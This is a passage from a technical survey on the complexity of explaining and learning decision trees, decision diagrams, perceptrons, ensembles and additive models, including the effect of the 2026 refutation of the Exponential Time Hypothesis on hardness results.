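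### From DT-FOIL to ExplAIner

The next language, DT-FOIL, applies only to decision trees. It adds the statement x ≼ y, which means that x has at most as many known values as y. It also restricts quantifiers that involve the model to the nodes and leaves of the tree. For example, a reason is sufficient if every leaf whose path does not conflict with it has the right answer. A tree with 1,000 leaves has only 1,999 nodes to try, so evaluating any DT-FOIL formula takes polynomial time. Checking that a reason is shortest is coNP-complete for trees, so DT-FOIL cannot express shortest reasons unless P = NP.

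Arenas and colleagues therefore brought back unrestricted quantifiers but did not allow them to alternate. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach beyond trees. Its language, ExplAIner, works for every kind of model on which AllPos and AllNeg are decidable in polynomial time. This includes trees, FBDDs, and circuits that are both deterministic and decomposable. Perceptrons also qualify, because their worst completion is easy to find, but multilayer neural networks don't unless P = NP.

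An ExplAIner formula has three layers:

- **Statements about partial instances alone**, built from ⊆ and ≼. These take polynomial time. For two partial instances, for example, the answer depends only on how many features show each of the nine possible pairs of values.
- **Statements about the model**, which add AllPos, AllNeg and ∃. The quantifier ∀ may range only over partial instances with a single known value, of which there are just 2n. These statements are in NP, because a program can check a proposed witness quickly.
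- **Combinations** of such statements with "and", "or" and "not".

In this language, "y is a shortest sufficient reason for x" becomes:

SR(x, y) ∧ ¬∃z (SR(x, z) ∧ z ≺ y)

Here z ≺ y means that z has fewer known values than y. To check a proposed reason on a tree, a program checks the first part in one pass, then makes one call to a SAT solver to rule out a shorter reason. For any fixed formula, the number of solver calls stays the same however large the model is. Theorists describe the solver as an *NP oracle*, an imaginary device that answers any NP question immediately.

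Arenas and colleagues call this tractable, but it is a weaker guarantee than polynomial time, since a single solver call may take exponentially long. They accept the weaker standard because the models are often moderate in size and SAT solvers have worked well on them. ExplAIner can express both questions in the earlier table, so each needs only one solver call, even on the kind of model for which that question is hard.

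### Finding an answer can be harder than checking one

Users usually want the program to find a reason rather than check one, but finding one can be much harder for ExplAIner. Suppose a model's features fall into three groups: the loan terms, which the bank sets; fixed facts about the applicant; and things the applicant can still change. The bank wants terms under which every applicant has some way to be accepted. Checking proposed terms on a tree needs only one solver call, because the program only has to look for an applicant who has no way to be accepted. To find such terms, the program has to search for ones that work for every possible applicant.

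Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time program can solve every search of this form on trees, even with polynomially many calls to an NP oracle. This assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, meaning that its higher levels contain problems such programs cannot solve. The proof again uses a spine with side trees, but each side tree now represents one of several alternative conditions, and the end of the spine rejects. Some completion of the spine features is then accepted exactly when at least one alternative holds.

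A smaller language, Opt-FOIL, avoids this problem. The user describes what counts as an answer in the second layer of ExplAIner and supplies an order that determines which answers are better. For a shortest reason, the description is SR and the order is ≺. The program finds any answer, then repeatedly uses the solver to find a better one until none exists. Arenas and colleagues prove that this takes polynomially many steps for every order a user can define in the first layer.

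Changing the order lets Opt-FOIL express other questions, such as minimum change and its opposite, the largest number of features that can change while the answer stays the same. It can also find a minimal reason while ignoring one feature, such as gender, when comparing reasons. For a reason that two applicants share, the description requires that it be sufficient for both.

The 2023 paper includes a program for the version of Opt-FOIL restricted to trees. It takes on the order of seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. The time to find minimal sufficient reasons depended strongly on the size of the tree, while the time to find the largest harmless change seemed to depend only on the number of features. The program covers all the questions in the paper but not the whole language, because the general method for first-layer statements runs in polynomial time with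 a constant factor too large for practical use.

The researchers tried it on trees with 500 leaves that recognise handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. In one image of a 3, turning a single pixel white changed the answer. In an image of an 8, flipping every pixel at once left the answer unchanged. For a tree that detects 1s, pixels around the centre determined the answer on every possible image, so cropping the borders would not affect any decision.

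## What keeps inspection tractable: size, number of trees and restricted inputs

The fast methods for trees and diagrams take time polynomial in the size of the written-out model. They are of little use if the model is too large to write out, which can happen even when the same rule is tiny in another format.

### The same rule in different formats

A tree for the rule "an odd number of the n features are 1" has 1,048,576 leaves when n is 20. An ordered diagram for the same rule needs 39 nodes, one for the first feature and two for each later one. No perceptron can express the rule for two or more features. For the rule "more than half of the features are 1", used in the earlier example with twenty-one features, a perceptron needs one weight per feature, while the ordered diagram grows with the square of n and the tree grows exponentially.

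The order of the tests can matter as much as the format. Suppose a bank has 20 pairs of checks and accepts anyone who passes both checks in at least one pair. An ordered diagram that tests the two checks of each pair one after the other has 40 test nodes. If it tests the first check of every pair before any of the second checks, its branches have to record which first checks the applicant passed, and it needs 2,097,150 test nodes. Bryant used a rule of this form in 1986 to show the effect of the order.

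For some rules, no feature order gives a small ordered diagram. One example is "count the 1s, then answer with the value of the feature at that position", so an instance with three 1s gets the value of x₃. Bryant proved in 1991 that every ordered diagram for this rule is exponentially large. The rule does have FBDDs of polynomial size, because their paths can test the features in different orders.

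Other rules have no small FBDD either. Suppose 40 workers have to fill 40 shifts, with one feature for each worker-shift pair. The rule accepts a rota if every worker has exactly one shift and every shift has exactly one worker. Any FBDD for this rule has at least 137,846,528,820 test nodes.

Changing any single value spoils a valid rota, so the path for a valid rota must test all 1,600 features. When such a path has found its twentieth 1, it has matched some set of 20 workers with some set of 20 shifts. If two valid rotas are at the same node at this point, some instance follows the first rota's path up to the node and the second rota's path after it, because no path tests a feature twice. The diagram accepts this instance, so it must be a valid rota. That is only possible if both rotas had used the same set of workers and the same set of shifts, although they may have paired them differently.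 At most 20! × 20! rotas can agree on both sets, so dividing the total of 40! valid rotas by 20! × 20! gives the number of nodes above. For 100 workers, the same calculation gives about 10²⁹.

A diagram that is allowed to test features twice needs only 6,320 nodes for the 40 workers. It checks the rota worker by worker, then shift by shift. But the fast methods don't work on it.

| Rule | Tree | Ordered diagram | FBDD | Perceptron |
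|---|---|---|---|---|
| An odd number of features are 1 | exponential | linear | linear | impossible |
| More than half of the features are 1 | exponential | quadratic | at most quadratic | one weight per feature |
| Answer with the feature at the position given by the count | exponential | exponential | polynomial | impossible |
| The rota is valid | exponential | exponential | exponential | impossible |

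### Compiling a classifier into a diagram

If a question is hard to answer in a model's own format, a program can translate the model into a decision diagram and answer it there. Shih, Choi and Darwiche did this for naive Bayes classifiers, which become perceptrons when their probabilities are converted to logarithms. The program fixes the features one at a time and merges partial instances if their decisions match for every setting of the remaining features.

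In a perceptron with weights 52, 31, 20 and 11 and threshold 60, the first three features contribute 52 if only x₁ is 1 among them, and 51 if only x₂ and x₃ are. In both cases the perceptron accepts exactly when x₄ is 1, so they can share one node, whereas the table used earlier for counting would have kept 51 and 52 in separate columns. The same node works for any sum from 49 to 59. The program stores this range with the node so that it can recognise later partial instances that belong there without trying their completions. The finished diagram has six test nodes.

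Merging limits the diagram's growth from both ends. Each of the first features can at most double the number of nodes. When m features are left, their weights can produce at most 2ᵐ different sums, so the decision is still open in fewer than 2ᵐ different situations. For 30 features, these limits guarantee fewer than 100,000 test nodes, compared with about a billion instances. For 100 features, they guarantee only that there are fewer than about 3.4 quadrillion test nodes.

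Like the counting table, diagrams stay small when the weights are small whole numbers, but they can become very large when the weights are large and irregular. Hosaka and colleagues proved in 1997 that some perceptrons have no small ordered diagram under any variable order. No program can translate every perceptron into an FBDD in polynomial time unless #P problems can be solved in polynomial time, because one pass over the FBDD would count the perceptron's accepted instances, which is a #P-hard problem. These limits showed up in the earlier comparison, where the translation succeeded for only nine of 37 naive Bayes classifiers.

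A bank could round its perceptron's weights before compiling it into a decision diagram, to keep the diagram small. Any answers from the diagram would then be about the rounded model, so the bank should also use that model to make its decisions. It should keep the perceptron as well, because finding a shortest sufficient reason is easy for a perceptron but NP-hard for decision diagrams in general.

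### Finding a small tree

Even when a small tree exists, it may be hard to find. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025) notes that it is NP-hard to decide whether a tree of a given size or depth can represent a dataset. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, proved that finding a smallest tree stays hard even if the program can look up the correct output for any input. It also stays hard when the function is given as a larger tree, so unless P = NP, a program can't quickly find the smallest tree equivalent to a given one, though it can quickly check whether two trees are equivalent.

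Their proof starts from the NP-hard problem of finding a graph's smallest *vertex cover*, a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Koch and colleagues give each vertex a feature and use the rule "exactly two features are 1, and they are the two ends of an edge". In a decision tree for this rule, the path on which every test finds a 0 must test at least one end of every edge. If it skipped both ends of some edge, the instance with only 0s would reach the same leaf as the instance in which just those two features are 1, although the rule rejects the first and accepts the second. The vertices whose features are tested on this path therefore form a vertex cover, so a graph that needs a large cover needs a larger tree.

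This effect alone is too weak. For a graph with 100 vertices and 300 edges, a cover of 50 vertices guarantees a tree of size at most 30,350. If every cover has at least 55 vertices, the proof only shows that the tree has size at least 355. These ranges overlap, so it may be impossible to tell from the size of the smallest tree which case applies. Koch and colleagues therefore use a larger rule that multiplies the part of the size that depends on the cover. With a multiplier of 10,000, the size is at most 3,530,000 in the first case and at least 3,550,000 in the second, so the ranges no longer overlap.

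*Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) shows that learning a decision tree remains hard even if the tree may be larger than the smallest one by any constant factor.

Finding an optimal tree is easier for some datasets than for others. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) gives a method whose running time is (δDs)ˢ times a polynomial, where s is the number of tests in the tree, D is the largest number of values a feature can take, and δ is the largest number of features in which two examples of different classes differ. With 0/1 features and δ = 4, (δDs)ˢ is about 100 million for s = 5 and about 10¹⁹ for s = 10. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* describes letting the tree misclassify a few examples as a way to make the best tree substantially smaller.

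### What the refuted hypothesis takes away

Many results on the difficulty of learning trees rest on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. One of these was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's algorithm refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, found by an internal Claude model and checked in the proof language Lean.

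The speedup is small. For a million variables, the exponent in OpenAI's running time is about 0.97n, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring any constant factor. But any improvement of this kind is enough to break a proof that assumed ETH.

These proofs concern programs that receive random examples labelled by an unknown tree of size s and must output a tree that predicts well. The fastest known method, published by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler in 1989, takes time around n^(log s) for n features, and its output can be much larger than the original tree. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) lists the known limits on faster methods and the assumption behind each. Some of these limits come from *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022). The next table adds how the refutation affects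 each assumption.

| Limit on learning trees | Assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method finds a tree of the original size | SAT has no randomised polynomial-time algorithm | stands |
| The same, if the output may be slightly larger | SAT has no randomised quasi-polynomial algorithm | stands |
| The same, for output of any size | SAT has no randomised algorithm that takes time 2^(n^λ) with λ below 1 | stands |
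| The same, for a tree that is barely better than guessing | FPT ≠ W[1] | stands |
| Learning takes time of about n^(log log s) | ETH for randomised algorithms | loses its support |
| Learning a tree of polynomial size takes time n^((log n)^c), for some c above 0 | ETH | loses its support |
| Learning a tree of polynomial size takes time of about n^(log n) | Gap-ETH, a stronger form of ETH | loses its support |

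Koch and colleagues list ETH as the assumption for the third row, but the theorem assumes less. *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes* (Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues, 2007) proves it assuming only that no randomised algorithm solves SAT in time 2^(n^λ) for any λ below 1, even 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this assumption, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^λ for every such λ.

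So it is still unlikely that any program can learn trees in polynomial time. The refutation removes most of the evidence that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's method is close to the best possible. In *The Complexity of Learning Decision Trees*, Koch (2025) argues that the method is close to the best possible unless a version of the set cover problem is easy to approximate. The refutation doesn't contradict the assumption that this version is hard to approximate, but Koch and colleagues cited results based on ETH as evidence for it in 2022.

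The bounds that relied on ETH have lost their proof but may still be true, as Computational Complexity points out about the consequences of ETH in general. The new algorithms don't lead to a faster method for learning trees. Many of the lost bounds may also be recovered in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which only rules out algorithms that take time 2^(L^(1−ε)) on formulas of length L, for any fixed ε above 0. For example, if a polynomial-time translation turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a problem of size n, where n is at most s², then under this hypothesis no algorithm solves the problem in time 2^(n^0.49). ETH would have ruled out every exponent that grows more slowly than √n.

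Because of this, another 2022 result by Koch and colleagues probably still holds. It says that telling whether a function is close to a tree of depth d takes time exponential in some power of d, and it remains true if that power is slightly smaller, since the result doesn't specify it. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is less suited to bounds like n^(log log s), because it can't be used to separate exponents that differ only by logarithmic factors.

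The earlier proof that finding a sufficient reason with at most k features in a tree is W[2]-hard doesn't use ETH, so the refutation doesn't affect it. Concluding that no fixed-parameter method exists does require an assumption, but FPT ≠ W[1] is enough. This assumption states that no algorithm finds k mutually connected vertices in an n-vertex graph in time f(k) · nᶜ, for any computable function f and constant c. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], but nobody has shown the reverse, so FPT ≠ W[1] may still hold even though ETH is false (Molter (2026), *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*).

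Claims about exact exponents are more fragile. *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search* (2025) reports that finding a tree with at most s tests is W[1]-hard for s, which still means that a fixed-parameter method is unlikely. It also reports that no algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than s unless ETH fails. ETH has failed, so this result no longer rules out a method that takes N^(√s) steps on a dataset of size N. For s = 9 and N = 10,000, that would be 10¹² steps instead of 10³⁶, but nobody knows such a method.

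None of the hardness results described earlier for explaining trees, diagrams and perceptrons depends on ETH. They assume P ≠ NP or similar statements about larger classes. Kozachinskiy's result on nearly sufficient reasons assumes that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, and the new algorithms are far slower than quasi-polynomial.

### Votes of several models

Random forests and boosted trees combine the votes of several trees because the combined vote is usually more accurate than a single tree. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan and colleagues found that the number of trees affects how hard an ensemble is to interpret more than the size of the trees does.

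A vote of a few trees is easy to inspect because a program can combine them into a single tree. It attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, then labels each final leaf with the majority vote. As Komusiewicz and colleagues note, k trees with s tests each become one tree with at most (s + 1)ᵏ − 1 tests. For example, three trees that each test one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ form the two-of-three rule, and their combined tree has 2³ − 1 = 7 tests. Two of these don't affect the answer, and removing them leaves the five-test tree from the beginning.

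Attaching trees can make a path test the same feature twice, but a program can easily delete the contradictory branches. It can then use all the fast methods for single trees, so if the number of trees k is fixed, it can check reasons, find a minimum change, count completions and compute SHAP scores in polynomial time. Three trees with 100 tests each give at most 1,030,300 tests, which a computer can handle, but ten such trees can give about 10²⁰.

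This growth is unavoidable in general. The rule "at least eleven of the twenty-one features are 1" is a majority vote of 21 trees that each test one feature, but any single equivalent tree has at least 705,432 leaves. Komusiewicz and colleagues prove a similar bound for votes of larger trees on numerical features.

Making the trees smaller doesn't remove the difficulty if there are many of them. A program can turn any decision set with m rules into a vote of small trees. One tree for each rule accepts when that rule matches, and another m − 1 trees always accept, so the vote accepts whenever at least one rule matches. Deciding whether a decision set accepts every instance is coNP-complete even if no rule has more than three conditions, so the same question is hard for votes of trees with at most three tests each. Trees with a single test are an exception. Each one contributes one of two fixed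 amounts, so a weighted vote of them is a perceptron.

| Question | One tree | A fixed number of trees | Any number of trees | One perceptron | Two perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | NP-complete | complete for the second level | P | at least coNP-hard |
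| Counting completions | P | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

With perceptrons, the jump in complexity comes at two models, because together they can test whether some weights add up to exactly a given total, which is the Subset Sum problem. Unlike two trees, two perceptrons can't generally be merged into a single model of the same type. For example, no single perceptron can express "exactly one of two features is 1", which combines the perceptrons x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. For a fixed number of perceptrons, a program can efficiently track their sums in a table only if the weights are small, because large weights may produce exponentially many combinations of sums.

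### Additive models and the type of input

A perceptron gives each feature a fixed weight. A *generalised additive model* replaces the weight with a curve, so the score for age, for example, can rise until 50 and then fall. The model adds up the features' scores and, if it is a classifier, compares the total with a threshold. People often recommend such models as interpretable because a reader can look at each curve separately.

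*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) finds that the difficulty of explaining these models depends on the type of input. It compares inputs that take values from a short list, whole numbers from a large range, and continuous numbers. It also compares models whose curves are splines (smoothly joined polynomials) with models that compute each curve using a neural network or boosted trees. The table gives the results for classifiers that use splines or neural networks.

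| Inputs and curves | Sufficient reasons (checking or shortest) | Minimum change | Does a feature never matter? | Counting and SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of values, any curves | P | P | coNP-complete | #P-complete |
| Large range of whole numbers, splines | P | P | coNP-complete | #P-complete |
| Large range of whole numbers, neural networks | coNP-hard | NP-complete | coNP-complete | #P-complete |
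| Continuous, splines | P | P | P | #P-complete |
| Continuous, neural networks | coNP-hard | NP-complete | coNP-complete | #P-complete |

To check a sufficient reason, a program needs the lowest and highest score that each feature left open by the reason could get. If each feature has a short list of possible values, the program can try them all. For 20 features with 100 values each, that takes 2,000 evaluations, even if every curve is a large neural network. If the curves are splines, the program can find their lowest and highest points by calculus. It can then sort the features by how much each could lower the total, as it does for a perceptron.

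A neural network can be hard to inspect even if its only input is a single large number. If the input is a whole number up to a billion, the network can extract its 30 binary digits, treat them as separate yes/no values and check whether they satisfy a logical formula. Finding the highest point of the network's curve then means solving the formula, even though the curve could in principle be drawn.

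Bassan and colleagues give boosted trees the same complexity entries as neural networks. Unless P = NP, this can't be right for ordinary trees that only compare a single input number with thresholds, so the hardness must come from a more powerful kind of tree. The sum of ordinary trees like these is constant between neighbouring thresholds, so a program can find its lowest and highest values by trying one number from each interval.

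Checking whether a feature can ever change the answer is easier with continuous inputs. In the earlier perceptron with weights 2, 2, 2 and 1 and threshold 4, the fourth feature never matters for 0/1 inputs. If the features could take any value between 0 and 1, the first three could contribute 3.5 to the sum, and the fourth would then decide the answer. The check is hard for 0/1 inputs because there are gaps between the possible sums. Splines on continuous inputs leave no gaps, so a program only has to check whether the feature's curve is flat and whether the total can cross the threshold.

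Bassan and colleagues found no such dependence on the type of input for decision trees. A tree's tests divide each numerical feature into a limited number of ranges, and all values within a range have the same effect.

### Requiring inputs to be realistic

All the methods so far let open features take any combination of values, including impossible ones. Amir and colleagues give the example of a tree that classifies images as 0 or 1. The values of some pixels might guarantee the same answer for every image of a 0 or a 1 that shares them, but not for a picture of a cat. A *filter*, a second model that classifies inputs as realistic or unrealistic, can exclude such pictures. A set of values is then a sufficient reason if every realistic completion gets the same answer.

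They prove that explaining a model with a filter is at least about as hard as answering the same kind of question about the filter. A tree with a single test is enough to show the problem. Suppose the tree answers with the value of y, and the features a and b have no effect on it. The filter treats an instance as realistic if y is 1 or if a and b satisfy this formula:

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

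The instance a = 1, b = 1, y = 1 gets the answer 1. Without the filter, y = 1 is the only minimal reason. With the filter, the empty set is a sufficient reason when no realistic instance has y = 0, that is, when the formula has no solution. Here the formula has one solution, a = 0 and b = 1, so the empty set is not sufficient. The same construction works for any formula, so checking a reason becomes coNP-hard. Finding a realistic instance with the other answer requires solving the formula, and counting such instances requires counting its solutions.

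A program can check reasons for a tree's answer without an exponential search if the restrictions on inputs are Horn rules, such as "if a and b, then c" or "not both a and b". For each path to another answer, the program fixes the values that the path and the proposed reason require. If these don't conflict, it applies the rules to find other features that must be 1, until it reaches a contradiction or nothing new follows. If there is no contradiction, setting all remaining features to 0 satisfies every rule, so the proposed reason has a realistic counterexample. A rule such as "a or b" would force the program to choose which feature to set to 1, and many such choices can lead to an exponential search.

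In the earlier loan tree, the rule "if over 60, then over 40" again makes "over 60" a sufficient reason for accepting the 70-year-old without a home. One path to refusal requires "over 60" to be false, which contradicts the reason. The other requires "over 40" to be false, which the rule makes impossible for anyone over 60.

Horn rules can still make some questions hard to answer for some models. Suppose a tree accepts exactly those customers who take a certain package, and the bank doesn't allow customers with the package to hold both products of certain pairs. To be accepted, a customer who holds every product but not the package must take the package and give up at least one product from each forbidden pair. Finding the smallest such change is the vertex cover problem, so minimum change becomes NP-hard even for a tree with one test.

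On FBDDs, even checking a reason becomes hard when Horn rules restrict the inputs. The earlier proof about two diagrams gave each appearance of a feature its own copy and used the second diagram to check that the copies agreed. Horn rules of the form "if one copy is 1, so is the other" can replace that second diagram. Checking remains tractable on trees because the method goes through the paths one by one, but a diagram may have exponentially many paths.

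If the filter is itself a tree, a program can attach the model to the leaves where the filter accepts and mark the other leaves as impossible. A filter with 200 tests and a model with 100 give a combined tree with at most 20,300 tests. All the fast methods for single trees work on this tree once they ignore the impossible leaves. Two perceptrons can't be combined in this way. Amir and colleagues prove more generally that, assuming P ≠ NP, trees and neural networks can incorporate a filter of their own kind, but linear classifiers can't.

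A bank could also count only its past applicants as realistic. A program would then check a reason by running the model on every past applicant who shares the values in the reason, which is fast for any kind of model. But the reason would guarantee nothing about a new applicant whose combination of values isn't in the records.
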